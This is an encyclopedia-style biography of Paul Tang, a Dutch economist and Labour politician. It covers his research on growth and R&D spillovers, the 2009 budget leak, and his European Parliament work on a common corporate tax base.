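# Paul Tang: economist, Dutch Labour politician and Member of the European Parliament

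## Training and research as an economist, to 2007

Paul Tang (born 1967) is a Dutch economist and a politician of the Partij van de Arbeid (PvdA), the Dutch Labour Party, which has since merged with the green party GroenLinks into PRO (Progressief Nederland). He worked as a government economist from 1995, sat in the Dutch House of Representatives from 2007 to 2010 and in the European Parliament from 2014 to 2024, and joined the city government of Almere, near Amsterdam, in May 2024. He spent his first ten years as a government economist at the CPB Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, which is funded by the Dutch government but independent. The CPB makes the official forecasts of the Dutch economy, and its economists also analyse policy and write longer research papers. Tang produced most of his published work from before politics there, nearly all of it with co-authors.

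### Growth theory

Tang took his degree in economics at the University of Amsterdam in 1991 and stayed in academic research for a few years, studying why economies grow. Increases in the number of workers and machines always leave a sizable part of a country's growth unexplained. Van der Ploeg and Tang (1992), in *The Macroeconomics of Growth*, surveyed attempts to explain this remainder, which economists call the Solow residual.

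The older, neoclassical theory did not explain technological progress. New knowledge reached everyone at once and free of charge, and education and research played no part; in a CPB account of the theory, technology is manna from heaven. In the 1980s Paul Romer and Robert Lucas built models in which growth comes from inside the economy, from firms that pay for research and people who invest in schooling, which is why the approach is called endogenous growth theory. It matters for policy because a firm that makes a discovery rarely captures all the benefit. If others profit without paying, firms will do less research than would be good for the country, and a subsidy may raise growth.

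Tang's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Economic Growth and Imperfect Markets* (2001), belongs to this field. The University of Amsterdam's academic register entry, *P.J.G. Tang, 1967*, dates the doctorate to 29 March 2001, when he had been at the CPB for about six years. It lists income distribution and government policy among the thesis's subjects. His supervisors were Casper van Ewijk and Rick van der Ploeg, who was also a politician and had been Tang's co-author in 1992.

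### Research spillovers

In *Sectoral Productivity Growth and R&D Spillovers in the Netherlands* (2002), Tang, Bas Jacobs and Richard Nahuis used Dutch data to test whether a small country could copy the results of foreign research instead of paying for its own, given that most of the world's research happens abroad. Jacobs worked at the University of Amsterdam, and Nahuis at the CPB and Nijmegen University.

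A spillover is a benefit of research that goes to someone who did not pay for it. In a rent spillover, a supplier improves a machine but competition keeps the price down, so the buyer gets part of the improvement for free. In a knowledge spillover, engineers learn from what another firm has made.

The authors used eleven sectors, seven in manufacturing and four in services, with yearly data from 1973 to 1992. For each sector they calculated a stock of research and development (R&D): all past spending, minus 15% a year for knowledge going out of date. They then calculated how much research reached each sector through its suppliers. Suppose construction firms buy metal products worth a tenth of their own output, and the metal industry's research stock grows by 10%. Construction then gets credit for growth of 1%. A third measure did the same for imported inputs, with each foreign country weighted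 by its share of Dutch imports. The equation they estimated was

$$\ln T_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_D D_{it} + \beta_I I_{it} + \beta_F F_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $T$ is the total factor productivity of sector $i$ in year $t$, meaning output after allowing for the labour and capital used. $D$, $I$ and $F$ are the logarithms of the sector's own research stock, the stock reaching it from other Dutch sectors and the stock reaching it from abroad. The constant $\alpha_i$ captures fixed differences between sectors, $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the error term, and extra terms control for the business cycle and for shocks common to all sectors in a given year.

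The elasticities, given as percentages, are about 37% for a sector's own research, 15% for research in other Dutch sectors and 3% for research abroad. So 10% more accumulated research in a sector goes with roughly 3.7% higher productivity there. The same increase in other Dutch sectors goes with about 1.5% higher productivity in that sector, and the same increase abroad with about 0.3%.

These are increases in the stock, which takes years to build. If a sector spends just enough to keep its stock level, spending 10% more for one year raises the stock by only 1.5% and productivity by a little over half a percent. Even so, the effect of a sector's own research is at the high end of what other economists had found. The authors also estimated returns separately and put the return to society at no less than around 30%.

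The foreign figure is the least reliable of the three. The authors had no trade data for services, so they assumed that no foreign research reached service sectors, which account for at least two-thirds of Dutch production. For manufacturing alone, the foreign elasticity is 12.9%, of which German research contributes 5.3 points. The authors still judged domestic research to be at least as important, even for manufacturing. They also warned that their significance levels should be interpreted with care, because all the series trend upwards over time, and that the research data for services are poor. When they estimated services separately, they could not distinguish the direct effect of a service sector's own research from zero.

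In an earlier version, *Sectoral productivity growth and R&D spillovers in the Netherlands* (1999), Tang, Jacobs and Nahuis put the elasticities at 35% for own research, 18% for research in other Dutch sectors and 7.5% for foreign research in manufacturing. The domestic estimates barely changed in the 2002 version, but the foreign one rose by more than two-thirds. Both versions report that doing research helps firms absorb foreign technology. In 1999 this held for services and not for manufacturing, whereas in 2002 the evidence was weakly significant for manufacturing and not for services, so it is hard to put much weight on this result.

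Jeroen Hinloopen, an economist at the Ministry of Economic Affairs, responded to the 1999 version in *Technology spillovers* (Hinloopen, 1999). He welcomed a study with Dutch data but disputed its premise that the Netherlands did too little research. Dutch research spending in 1996 was 2.09% of GDP, above the European average of 1.84%. About half of it was public money, and he thought the real problem was getting fundamental research to companies.

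He was also surprised by how little foreign research seemed to matter. The 1999 elasticity for the whole economy was 1.5%, against the 6% to 9% that David Coe and Elhanan Helpman had found in a well-known study of international spillovers. Hinloopen suspected the method, which assumed that knowledge spreads only through purchased inputs, and firms buy far more of those at home than abroad. The method also did not separate foreign research in a firm's own line of business from foreign research in other lines.

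Jacobs, Nahuis and Tang replied to Hinloopen in the same issue. They conceded that Dutch research spending had recovered, but said the largest employers' organisation still thought the country was behind. They said they had captured both kinds of spillover but could not separate them. They also argued that the fair comparison with Coe and Helpman was their own figure of 7.5% for manufacturing, which fell within the range.

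That last answer was weaker than it looked, as the 2002 paper more or less acknowledges, because Coe and Helpman's range covers the whole business sector and is not directly comparable with a figure for manufacturing. The paper also did what Hinloopen had asked for on another point, splitting foreign research into the same line of business and other lines, and found that the two had about the same total effect. The case for supporting Dutch research still holds because it rests on the domestic estimates, but the claim that research abroad matters little is much less secure. The recommendation was to stimulate research, provided the practical problems of doing so could be overcome.

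### The income gap with the United States

In March 2000 the leaders of the European Union, meeting in Lisbon, promised to make Europe the most competitive economy in the world by 2010 without giving up social cohesion. The reason was that Americans were much richer. Many people drew the conclusion that Europe should become more like America, with lower benefits and freer labour markets. De Groot, Tang and Nahuis (2004), in *Is the American Model Miss World?*, began by asking what the income gap consisted of. Production per inhabitant is a product of three things:

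$$\frac{Y}{P} = \frac{Y}{H} \times \frac{H}{L} \times \frac{L}{P}$$

$Y$ is production, $P$ the population, $H$ the hours worked and $L$ the number of people in work. The three factors are output per hour, hours per worker and the share of the population with a job. Their logarithms add up, so the gap can be divided among them. The table gives some of the differences from the United States that de Groot and colleagues calculated for 2003, in log points, which are close to percentages when small.

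| | Production per inhabitant | Output per hour | Hours per worker | Share of population in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | −25.0 | +5.0 | −35.2 | +5.2 |
| Denmark | −17.8 | +0.2 | −22.2 | +4.1 |
| France | −33.8 | +4.7 | −22.9 | −15.6 |
| Greece | −68.5 | −47.5 | +3.4 | −24.4 |
| EU (15 members) | −34.3 | −8.0 | −17.1 | −9.2 |

Dutch workers produced more per hour than Americans and a larger share of the population had a job, yet income per head was over a fifth lower, entirely because the average worker put in about 30% fewer hours. Greece, by contrast, did have a productivity problem. In the richer countries of northern and western Europe, the income gap mostly reflected more free time. Because income statistics leave out the value of free time, the authors did not treat the whole gap as a loss of welfare. High taxes could in principle lead people to work less than they would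 like, but the evidence the authors cited suggested that average tax rates had a small effect on hours.

To examine whether Europe's more equal incomes reduced employment there, the authors compared 18 rich countries over seven five-year periods from 1960 to 1995. They ran separate regressions for labour market participation (measured as the employed share of people of working age), unemployment and income inequality. The main explanatory variables were unemployment benefits relative to wages, how long benefits last, how strongly the law protects employees against dismissal, and spending per unemployed person on "active" policies such as training and help with finding work. They then added taxes on labour and the role of trade unions.

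Most policies involved trade-offs. Longer-lasting benefits were associated with less inequality but lower participation. Higher benefits were associated with less inequality but more unemployment, with no measurable change in participation. The proposed explanation is that good insurance also draws people into the labour market. But countries that spent more on active policies had higher participation, lower unemployment and less inequality. Among these policies, job-search help and other employment services had the strongest association with lower unemployment, at least three times as strong as for any other type. Measures for young people had no detectable effect.

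From this the authors concluded that redistribution need not reduce employment if countries combine it with active policies. Paying generous benefits for a short period looked like a good approach. They added that once a country has used up these opportunities, it again has to choose between more jobs and more equality.

The three-way breakdown is reliable because it is arithmetic, but the regressions are much less certain. The authors had figures on active policies for only two periods, from 1984 to 1994, and copied the nearest available value into the earlier periods. The 126 observations therefore contain much less information about these policies than 126 separate measurements would. The authors also could not control for fixed differences between countries, because institutions change too slowly. If Denmark and Sweden have some other advantage, the estimated effect of job-search help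 may include it.

Causation could also run the other way, because spending per unemployed person rises automatically when unemployment falls and the budget stays the same. De Groot and colleagues tried to address this by using spending from the previous period, and the result held. But most of the early values in the series are copies, so shifting everything by one period changes little. The check without any copied values is more reassuring. It leaves just 24 observations, but the association still holds for all three outcomes. Dropping Sweden, an extreme spender, made the link with participation stronger and the link with inequality statistically insignificant. The paper is therefore decent evidence that equal incomes and high employment can go together, since some countries managed it, but weaker evidence about how they did so.

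### Four Futures of Europe

The year before, Tang and his colleague Ruud de Mooij had published a book-length CPB study, *Four Futures of Europe* (2003). Ten countries were about to join the European Union, and several large members were putting off reform of their pensions and benefits. The study set out four scenarios, not predictions, against which governments could test decisions with long-term consequences. The CPB planned to use the scenarios in later studies of ageing, energy and the welfare state.

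De Mooij and Tang reduced a long list of uncertainties to two. The first was whether countries would manage to cooperate, in the EU and in bodies such as the World Trade Organization. The second was whether governments under pressure from ageing, rising wage inequality and mobile capital would keep their large public responsibilities or leave more to private initiative. Two possible outcomes for each gave four futures. They wrote a story for each future and ran it through WorldScan, the CPB's model of the world economy, to get consistent figures. The table shows their assumptions, including what happens to company taxes, and the resulting growth for the 15 countries then in the EU.

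| Scenario | International cooperation | Public or private | Taxes on companies and capital | GDP growth per year, 2000–2020 and 2020–2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Europe | Broad, including climate | Public, with reforms | Countries agree on a minimum company tax rate | 1.8%, then 1.3% |
| Regional Communities | Mainly within a core of rich countries | Public, with reform blocked | A common company tax base and a common rate | 1.1%, then 0.2% |
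| Global Economy | On trade and markets only | More private | Taxes on capital fall under competition | 2.7%, then 2.3% |
| Transatlantic Market | Mainly a market shared with the United States | More private | Countries go on competing | 2.3%, then 1.6% |

The two fast-growing scenarios also have more inequality and do more harm to the environment. Regional Communities, which goes furthest in harmonising company tax, grows slowest. This doesn't show how the tax affects growth, because the authors also assumed trade barriers and blocked reforms in that scenario.

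De Mooij and Tang make their argument about tax in section 7.4 of the study. They apply the principle of subsidiarity, by which the EU should act only where countries acting alone do badly. They weigh cross-border effects and the savings from acting at a larger scale against differences between countries in circumstances and preferences, and the advantage of governments that answer to their own voters.

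The authors found only a weak case for European rules on social policy. Average social spending in the EU had risen from 20.1% of GDP in 1980 to 23.8% in 1998, despite the common fear that countries would cut benefits to attract business. The authors saw almost no savings from scale, and national welfare states differed widely and would differ more once the new members joined.

Company tax looked different, because a country that lowers its rate may attract capital from its neighbours and has no reason to consider their loss. Those neighbours may then cut their rates too, until all the countries have to spend less or tax something else. The evidence that this was happening was mixed. In sixteen rich countries, the average statutory rate (the rate set in law) had fallen from 48% in 1982 to 35% in 2001. Effective rates, which also take account of deductions and so come closer to what companies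 pay, had fallen much less, because governments had trimmed deductions while cutting statutory rates.

De Mooij and Tang explained the pattern by separating factories from what they called paper profits. A multinational choosing where to build looks at the effective tax rate. Once it has subsidiaries in several countries, it can also choose where its profit appears, by adjusting the prices its subsidiaries charge each other or by having one lend to another. That choice depends on the statutory rate. If a subsidiary in a country with a 35% rate pays 100 euros of interest to a sister company in a country with a 15% rate, the group saves 20 euros in tax without earning anything extra. Governments that want to attract or keep such profits therefore have a reason to cut the statutory rate even when real investment hardly responds. They thought competition for real investment had so far been moderate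 but might intensify.

Every country had its own accounting rules and definition of profit. Companies spent heavily on tax planning, and tax offices spent heavily on checking them. A common tax base, meaning one set of rules for calculating profit, could save both money.

But national choice also had value. Even federations such as the United States, Canada and Switzerland allow local differences in tax, and a country may want higher company taxes to pay for better public services. EU governments were reluctant to give up the power to tax, and each could veto a common rule. Proposals for harmonisation in 1962, 1975 and 1992 had all failed.

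De Mooij and Tang concluded that the case for harmonising company taxes was much stronger than the case for a common social policy, and that the EU had its priorities the wrong way round. The CPB's press release for their *Four futures of Europe* (2003) explained that capital moves easily across borders and workers do not. But a common European corporate income tax was "probably a bridge too far", and more moderate forms of harmonisation might strike a better balance.

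It is not clear which moderate form they had in mind. A minimum rate and a common base would both qualify, but they solve different problems. By the study's reasoning, a common base would reduce the paperwork, but companies would still gain by moving profits on paper as long as statutory rates differed. The section cites earlier work by de Mooij and another CPB economist, Joeri Gorter, which suggests that the tax analysis owes at least as much to de Mooij as to Tang. Tang returned to the subject thirteen years later, as the MEP responsible for Parliament's position on a common corporate tax base.

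In September 2005 Tang left the CPB for the Ministry of Economic Affairs, where he became deputy director of the department for general economic policy. He entered the House of Representatives on 1 March 2007.

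## The Dutch House of Representatives and the 2014 European election, 2007–2014

Tang entered the House of Representatives on 1 March 2007. He had stood 35th on the PvdA's list in the November 2006 election, in which the party won 33 seats. The PvdA then joined a coalition with the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the smaller ChristenUnie under prime minister Jan Peter Balkenende. Dutch ministers cannot keep a seat in parliament, so when several PvdA members joined the cabinet, their seats went to the next candidates on the list, including Tang.

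He gave his first speech on 11 April, in an emergency debate on excessive executive pay, a subject he kept returning to. In mid-2007 he succeeded Ferd Crone as the party's spokesman on finance and tax. Within about a year the financial crisis had made the job awkward, because Wouter Bos, the finance minister who had to rescue the banks, was also the leader of the PvdA. Tang generally had to defend the government's budget, but he wanted tougher rules on bonuses than the government did.

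### Bankers and the budget

Both sides of this showed on 16 December 2009, when the Tweede Kamer (House of Representatives) debated the autumn budget update. Ewout Irrgang of the Socialist Party (SP) opened with the cost of supporting the banks. The state had taken over tens of billions of euros in bad loans from ING, a Dutch bank and insurer, and statisticians had since decided to count this as government debt, which added €20 billion. About €4 billion more was going to ABN Amro. The cabinet was raising the state pension age to 67, while Bos was relying on a code of conduct written by the bankers and had rejected a tax on bonuses like Britain's. Irrgang asked why Bos was so gentle with the people who had caused the crisis and so hard on pensioners.

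Tang interrupted to ask whether being harder on bankers would help pensioners or workers. He said the deficit was growing mainly because people and companies were paying less tax, and the debt mainly because of money that went to them rather than to the banks. He suggested that Irrgang was burying his head in the sand.

Irrgang agreed about the deficit. He said a levy on banks would bring in some money but could not be the whole solution. His own figures supported Tang here. Corporate tax revenue in 2009 was €5.2 billion lower than planned, and the expected revenue from the tax on house purchases had halved, a loss of €3.6 billion. He put the whole deficit at nearly 6% of GDP, which is more than €30 billion. That is larger than the ING item, so Tang was probably right about the debt too, at least for that year's borrowing. But Irrgang's main complaint was about fairness, and Tang's arithmetic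 is no answer to it, because a tax shortfall in a recession that bankers caused is still, indirectly, a cost of what they did.

Tang and Irrgang were allies on bonuses. Irrgang pointed out that the House had adopted their joint amendment the day before, and that the amendment relied on law, whereas Bos relied on a voluntary code.

### Freezing directors' shares

When a group of foreign banks bought ABN Amro in 2007, the options held by its departing chief executive, Rijkman Groenink, rose in value to €26 million. Advocatie, a Dutch legal news site, recalled his case when it reported on the amendment. A director who stands to gain that much from a takeover may find it hard to judge whether it is good for the company.

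Tang and Irrgang (2009), in *Amendement van de leden Tang en Irrgang*, proposed that directors of listed companies give up any gain from a merger or takeover on their shares in the company, or on rights to acquire them. The company would record the value of these holdings four weeks before the board decided on the merger or takeover and again four weeks after, and the director would pay the company any increase. If an outsider made a public bid, the second valuation would come four weeks after the bid ended.

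A director with 100,000 shares, worth €20 each at the first valuation and €26 at the second, would owe the company €600,000, even if she had sold none of them. She could pay in shares if the company agreed. The supervisory board, which oversees the directors in a Dutch company, would calculate the increase. It could still grant a separate reward for completing the deal if this fitted the company's normal pay policy.

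If the shares fell, the director would get nothing back, because Tang and Irrgang wanted directors to keep a reason to protect the company's value. The rule was therefore not quite a freeze, since it took away the director's gains from a deal but left her the losses. It would have stopped directors from favouring a takeover for personal gain, but it might have made some too reluctant to accept a good one.

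The two MPs tabled the amendment on 2 December 2009 to a bill on company boards. The House adopted it on 15 December as part of a related bill on private limited companies. The Senate's list of the House votes, *Overzicht van stemmingen in de Tweede Kamer* (2009), shows that the SP, the PvdA, GroenLinks, the ChristenUnie, the Party for the Animals and the far-right PVV supported it. Together they had 82 of the 150 seats. The CDA, the largest party in Tang's own coalition, did not vote for the amendment, and the CDA justice minister, Ernst Hirsch Ballin, had strongly advised against it. The House then passed the whole bill unanimously and sent it to the Senate.

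A few months later the justice ministry published a draft of another bill that would delete the rule again. On 21 April 2010 Tang wrote to ask for an urgent committee meeting about this. By the time it took place, on 22 June, he had left parliament. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2010), the record of that meeting, contains the fullest statement of the objections:

- Hirsch Ballin said that a director might have to pay without having received any money. The rule also covered shares that directors had bought themselves, and on those, he argued, they would pay twice.
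- An advisory committee on company law had warned, after the vote, that the rule might well conflict with the protection of property under the European Convention on Human Rights.
- Frans Weekers of the liberal VVD liked the purpose but could not see all the consequences. He had wanted advice from the Council of State, which reviews Dutch legislation, before he voted.

Ed Groot, who had taken over the subject for the PvdA, replied that directors could pay in shares and would hand over only the increase. Paying in shares deals with the shortage of cash. Handing over only the increase weakens the complaint about paying twice, because a director would keep whatever her shares had been worth before the deal. The property objection is harder to dismiss, because the rule took the whole rise in the share price between the two dates, even if the entire stock market had gone up. It also applied to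 shares a director had bought with her savings, not just those she had received as pay.

Hirsch Ballin preferred to let supervisory boards reduce promised bonuses, or reclaim paid ones, when the amounts were unreasonable. Groot objected that directors and ordinary citizens have very different ideas of what is reasonable, and said a fixed formula avoids the argument. Irrgang objected on constitutional grounds that a minister should not use a new bill to undo what the House had just decided, and he warned that the parties behind the amendment now had 85 seats.

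The government went ahead with its own bill, usually called the claw-back bill. According to an explanation in the papers of the Tweede Kamer, it gave supervisory boards the powers that Hirsch Ballin wanted, but also required them to adjust bonuses that became unconditional because of a public bid. Sharon Gesthuizen of the SP began her speech on the bill by recalling the 2009 amendment. The House passed the bill unanimously on 18 December 2012 (Eerste Kamer voting list, 2012). Tang and Irrgang had put takeover bonuses on the legislative agenda, although the government never accepted their method as written.

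### The budget leak of September 2009

Three months before the vote on the amendment, Tang had briefly lost the right to speak for his party on finance. The Dutch government presents its budget on the third Tuesday of September. The documents published that day include the budget memorandum (*Miljoenennota*), in which the finance minister explains the government's plans, and the economic outlook for the coming year (*Macro Economische Verkenning*), which is written by the CPB, Tang's old employer. Tang gave the outlook to the commercial television news service RTL Nieuws. RTL also had the memorandum, and many people assumed that Tang had supplied that too.

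The most detailed account is *Publiek geheim* (2010), the report of the Commissie Prinsjesdagstukken, a committee that the House set up afterwards. In 2009 the cabinet gave advance copies to parliament but not to journalists, because the budget had leaked so often before. From 4 p.m. on Friday 11 September, officials handed out boxes of documents to the party groups in the House, with five for each of the larger groups. The group leaders had signed a statement acknowledging that the contents were secret until 3.15 p.m. on Tuesday. Every page of the outlook and the memorandum had a watermark with the initials of the party that received it, but the covers had none.

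Much of the content was already public. On 12 August two newspapers, *Het Financieele Dagblad* and *NRC Handelsblad*, had printed figures from a draft of the CPB's outlook, including an economic contraction of 4.75% and unemployment of 8%. Both figures matched the final version. At 4.03 p.m. on the Friday, the news agency ANP published a long report with the deficit, the setbacks at several ministries and the effect on purchasing power. The public broadcaster NOS reported on teletext at 4.19 that the average household would lose a quarter of a percent in purchasing power, and put out an extra bulletin at 4.30. The committee concluded that ANP could not have written its report from the House's copies in three minutes. It considered it very unlikely that NOS had used them either, partly because NOS had details of the planned spending reviews that were not in the memorandum.

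On Saturday, an RTL journalist telephoned Tang, said he had the memorandum and read out a few sentences to prove it. Tang had joked in an earlier conversation that he would give RTL the outlook if it ever got the memorandum, and that afternoon he did so in a car park. RTL showed both documents on its 7.30 p.m. news, and when Tang came home that evening he found his copy back in his letterbox.

RTL also put a page of the outlook on its website, but it had not fully removed the watermark. On Sunday a contributor to GeenStijl, a Dutch blog, changed the brightness of the image and made out the letters "vd" and "A". At 5.29 p.m. GeenStijl reported that the PvdA had leaked the budget memorandum. The page came from the outlook, but the mistake persisted. DutchNews' *Labour finance spokesman leaked budget* was also imprecise, saying that Tang had admitted leaking "parts of Tuesday's budget presentation".

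That evening Tang telephoned the party leader and several colleagues to say that the page was from his copy. On Monday 14 September the leadership of the PvdA group removed him as spokesman for a month. He apologised to Gerdi Verbeet, who chaired the House, and promised to apologise to Balkenende as well. The House's governing board considered the party's measure sufficient and added no further punishment.

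The leak seems to have done little harm. DutchNews' *Budget leaked* summarises RTL's reporting, and its forecasts for the economy and unemployment, 4.75% and 8%, are the same ones the newspapers had printed a month earlier. RTL mostly gained a genuine document to show on television. But Tang, the finance spokesman of a governing party, had knowingly broken a secrecy rule that the chair of the PvdA group in the House had acknowledged in writing.

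### What the inquiry found

The House had wanted an investigation of everyone who had handled the papers. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van het Presidium* (2009), the letter that set out the committee's task, the Senate and the cabinet both refused to take part. The committee therefore looked only at what had happened inside the House. Its three members were a former head of the prosecution service, a former health minister and a former clerk of the House. They had the help of two seconded detectives and two forensic accountants, but could not compel anyone to answer.

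The Commissie Prinsjesdagstukken confirmed that RTL's copy of the outlook came from Tang, and found no sign that any other member or employee of a party group had leaked. It could not establish where RTL's copy of the memorandum came from. RTL had shown only the cover, which had no watermark, and had retyped the first chapter for its website. The page that appeared briefly on screen was from the previous year's memorandum. Including the groups' photocopies, 71 copies were circulating in the House alone, and more in the Senate and the ministries. The inquiry depended on people volunteering the truth, so it did not rule out a leak by someone else in the House.

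The committee also found that nobody had ever defined what the secrecy meant. Some groups thought they could make photocopies or consult outside experts and others did not, but all agreed that giving papers to a journalist was not allowed. Legally, a group leader's signature could not bind the other members. In the committee's view, a member who gave papers to a journalist might be guilty of breaking official secrecy, which carries a maximum penalty of a year in prison. But only the government or the House itself can order such a prosecution, which goes directly to the Supreme Court under a law of 1855. The House would have had three months to complete its investigation, without the power to search homes or tap telephones. The committee called this a "mission impossible" in any serious case and recommended modernising the law.

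### Outside parliament, 2010–2014

On 16 April 2010 Tang announced that he would not stand in the coming election, and he left the House on 17 June. He became a self-employed consultant and wrote a column for the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer*.

He also started the Taskforce Verzilveren (roughly, "task force on cashing in"), which looked at how people whose income or pension was too low could use the money tied up in their homes. For example, a retired couple with a €250,000 house and €50,000 left on the mortgage have €200,000 in home equity, but they cannot spend it directly. They can sell the house and move, or borrow against it, but a bank may refuse the loan because their income is low.

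### The 2014 European election

Tang returned to politics by running to be the PvdA's lead candidate in the May 2014 European election. He won the party contest in the first round with 52% of the vote.

The best-known idea in his platform was an unemployment norm alongside the budget norm. EU rules say that a country's budget deficit should not exceed 3% of GDP, and during the euro crisis governments cut spending to get below that limit while unemployment was high. Under the second norm, they would have had to answer for unemployment as well. The proposal was delicate for a PvdA candidate because his party was governing again, this time with the VVD, and its finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, chaired the meetings of euro-area finance ministers, who had to uphold the budget norm. A government can reduce its deficit by cutting spending or raising taxes, but it has much less control over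 how many people have jobs, so an unemployment norm needs to specify what a country must do when it misses the target.

He also campaigned on bank supervision and limits on top EU pay, continuing his work in the House. The PvdA won 9.4% of the vote and kept its three of the Netherlands' 26 seats. Tang took his seat on 1 July 2014 and led the party's small delegation.

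## Tax and financial legislation in the European Parliament, 2014–2024

When the European Commission proposes a law, a committee of the European Parliament appoints one of its members as rapporteur. The rapporteur drafts Parliament's amendments, works with the "shadow" rapporteurs of the other political groups to find a majority for them, and leads any negotiations with the member states. How much the rapporteur can change the law depends on the legislative procedure.

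Most financial regulation follows the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, must agree on the same text. The Council can approve it with a weighted majority of governments. Tax law follows the consultation procedure, in which Parliament gives an opinion that governments may ignore, and any one government can veto the proposal. Tang was rapporteur under both procedures. His finance reports led to laws, but his two reports on tax proposals did not, although they won large majorities in Parliament.

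Tang sat on the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs (ECON) for all ten years, and on the Budgets Committee in his first term. In February 2015 he joined TAXE, a temporary committee that Parliament created after the LuxLeaks documents showed how Luxembourg's tax office approved very low tax bills for multinationals. He also sat on two of its successors, TAXE 2 and TAX3. Between those two, Parliament also set up PANA, a committee of inquiry into the Panama Papers leak about offshore companies.

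In the May 2019 election Tang stood third on the PvdA's list. The party, led by Frans Timmermans, doubled its seats to six of the Netherlands' 26 and became the largest Dutch party in the European Parliament. In September 2020 he became the first chair of FISC, a permanent subcommittee on tax.

### A common tax base for companies

In October 2016 the Commission relaunched a company tax plan that governments had blocked since 2011, splitting it into two proposals. The first set out a common tax base, the shared rules for calculating profit. The second would add up a group's profits across the EU and divide the total among the countries where it did business. Tang became rapporteur for the first proposal, and Alain Lamassoure, a French member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), for the second.

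Delivorias (2018) explained in *Common corporate tax base (CCTB)* that, with only the common base in place, companies would still file a separate return in every country where they were taxable, and each country would still set its own rate. That left the problem of paper profits, which Tang and de Mooij had described in 2003. Adding up the subsidiaries' profits removes most of the gain from shifting them, because a loan or sale between two subsidiaries cancels out in the total.

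The Commission's formula for dividing the total gave equal weight to sales, assets and labour:

$$\text{share of country } c = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{S_c}{S} + \frac{A_c}{A} + \frac{L_c}{L}\right)$$

$S$, $A$ and $L$ are the group's sales, assets and labour in the whole EU, and the subscript $c$ marks the part in one country. Suppose a group earns €100 million, and one country has 20% of the group's sales, 30% of its assets and 40% of its labour. The average is 30%, so the country may tax €30 million. At a rate of 25%, it collects €7.5 million.

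Sales count where the customer is. The labour factor combines the wage bill with the number of employees, so that countries with low wages do not lose out. Osborne Clarke's *The EU Corporate reform package (II)* adds that only tangible assets count, since companies could too easily abuse a rule that included patents or financial assets. A letterbox subsidiary with no customers, buildings or staff would be allocated no profit, however much interest its sister companies paid it. But tax rates would still matter, because a group could lower its bill by moving actual jobs and factories.

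Tang wanted to go further than the Commission. His explanatory statement in the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a Council directive* (2018) called for a minimum tax rate and for lowering the revenue threshold from €750 million to €40 million, then abolishing it within five years. Evelyn Regner, an Austrian social democrat who drafted the legal affairs committee's opinion, proposed a minimum rate of 25%. She warned that governments unable to compete through deductions would compete harder on rates.

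The table compares the Commission's proposal, as Delivorias described it, with the text MEPs adopted, as the European Parliament's *Common corporate tax base* (2018) summarises it.

| | Commission, 2016 | Parliament, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory for | Groups with revenue above €750 million | The same groups at first, all companies within seven years |
| Order of the two plans | Common base first | Both at the same time |
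| Online companies | No special rule | Taxable where they have a "digital presence" |
| Limit on deducting net interest | €3 million or 30% of earnings, whichever is higher | €1 million or 10% of earnings, whichever is higher |
| Old losses | Deductible indefinitely | Deductible for five years |
| Research | Extra deduction of 50% of costs up to €20 million, and 25% above that | Tax credit of 10% of staff and similar costs, for costs up to €20 million |

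Tang had to accept the higher threshold and a slower timetable, and he did not get a general minimum rate, but the changes were still large. A company with earnings of €50 million before interest, tax and depreciation could have deducted up to €15 million of net interest under the Commission's rule, but only €5 million under Parliament's.

For companies in high-tax countries, the research credit was less generous than the Commission's extra deduction. A firm that spends €10 million on research staff and pays tax at 25% would save €1.25 million through the deduction and €1 million through the credit. At a tax rate of 12.5%, the deduction is worth €625,000, while the credit is still worth €1 million.

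The MEPs added the "digital presence" themselves. A company running a platform, search engine or advertising service from one country would be taxable in another if it had at least 1,000 users a month and earned more than €5 million a year there. According to *Common consolidated corporate tax base (CCCTB)* (Delivorias, 2018), Parliament also wanted data as a fourth factor in the formula. If all four factors counted equally and the country in the example had 10% of the data, it could tax €25 million instead of €30 million.

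Parliament adopted Tang's report on 15 March 2018 by 451 votes to 141, with 59 abstentions. Lamassoure's report passed by 438 votes to 145, with 69 abstentions (European Parliament, *MEPs approve new EU corporate tax plan which embraces “digital presence”*).

### The objections, and what happened to the plan

The parliaments of Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta and Sweden, and both chambers of the Dutch parliament, had formally objected that company tax was not a matter for the EU. Three EPP members, from the Netherlands, Ireland and Sweden, attached a minority opinion to Tang's report. They argued that the plan would do little against tax avoidance and would seriously harm national economies, and that nobody had calculated its effect on each country's revenue. They thought it better to work through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), where rich countries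 negotiate international tax rules.

The missing calculation was a serious gap, which Parliament itself called regrettable in its text. Governments would be giving up control over part of their revenue and could reasonably ask how much they might lose. Some small countries had good reason to worry. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and others, warned that the sales factor would move taxable income from small exporting countries to large consuming ones.

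The three were a minority in their group. On the eve of the vote, the EPP Group (2018) told finance ministers to stop blocking the plan.

Large companies mostly wanted the system to be optional. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, saw benefits in adding up profits across borders, but thought a common base alone would bring administrative costs and too little in return. It therefore agreed with Tang that the two parts should start together. The finance ministers refused to discuss dividing profits until they had settled the common base. Tang's approach made more economic sense, but it tied the easier half of the plan to the half that low-tax countries disliked most. This probably made little difference, since the ministers could not agree on the easier half either.

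Parliament had asked the Commission to use Article 116 of the EU treaty if the veto blocked the plan. That article allows the ordinary legislative procedure when differences between national laws distort competition. The Commission instead replaced the plan in September 2023 with a new proposal, Business in Europe: Framework for Income Taxation (BEFIT), which again required unanimity.

BEFIT also sets common rules and adds up profits, but for a transitional period it would divide the total according to the taxable profits each subsidiary reported in the previous three years. Profits that a group has already shifted to a low-tax country would therefore largely stay there. In its opinion of 13 November 2025, for which Regner was rapporteur, Parliament asked for a formula based on real activity. The European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament legislative resolution* (2026) called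 such a formula potentially "a promising way forward" but kept the transitional period.

BEFIT was still pending in mid-2026, and the Commission had announced the withdrawal of four other tax proposals. In its summary of the previous half-year, the Council of the European Union's *ECOFIN report on tax issues* (2026) lists progress only on VAT and tobacco.

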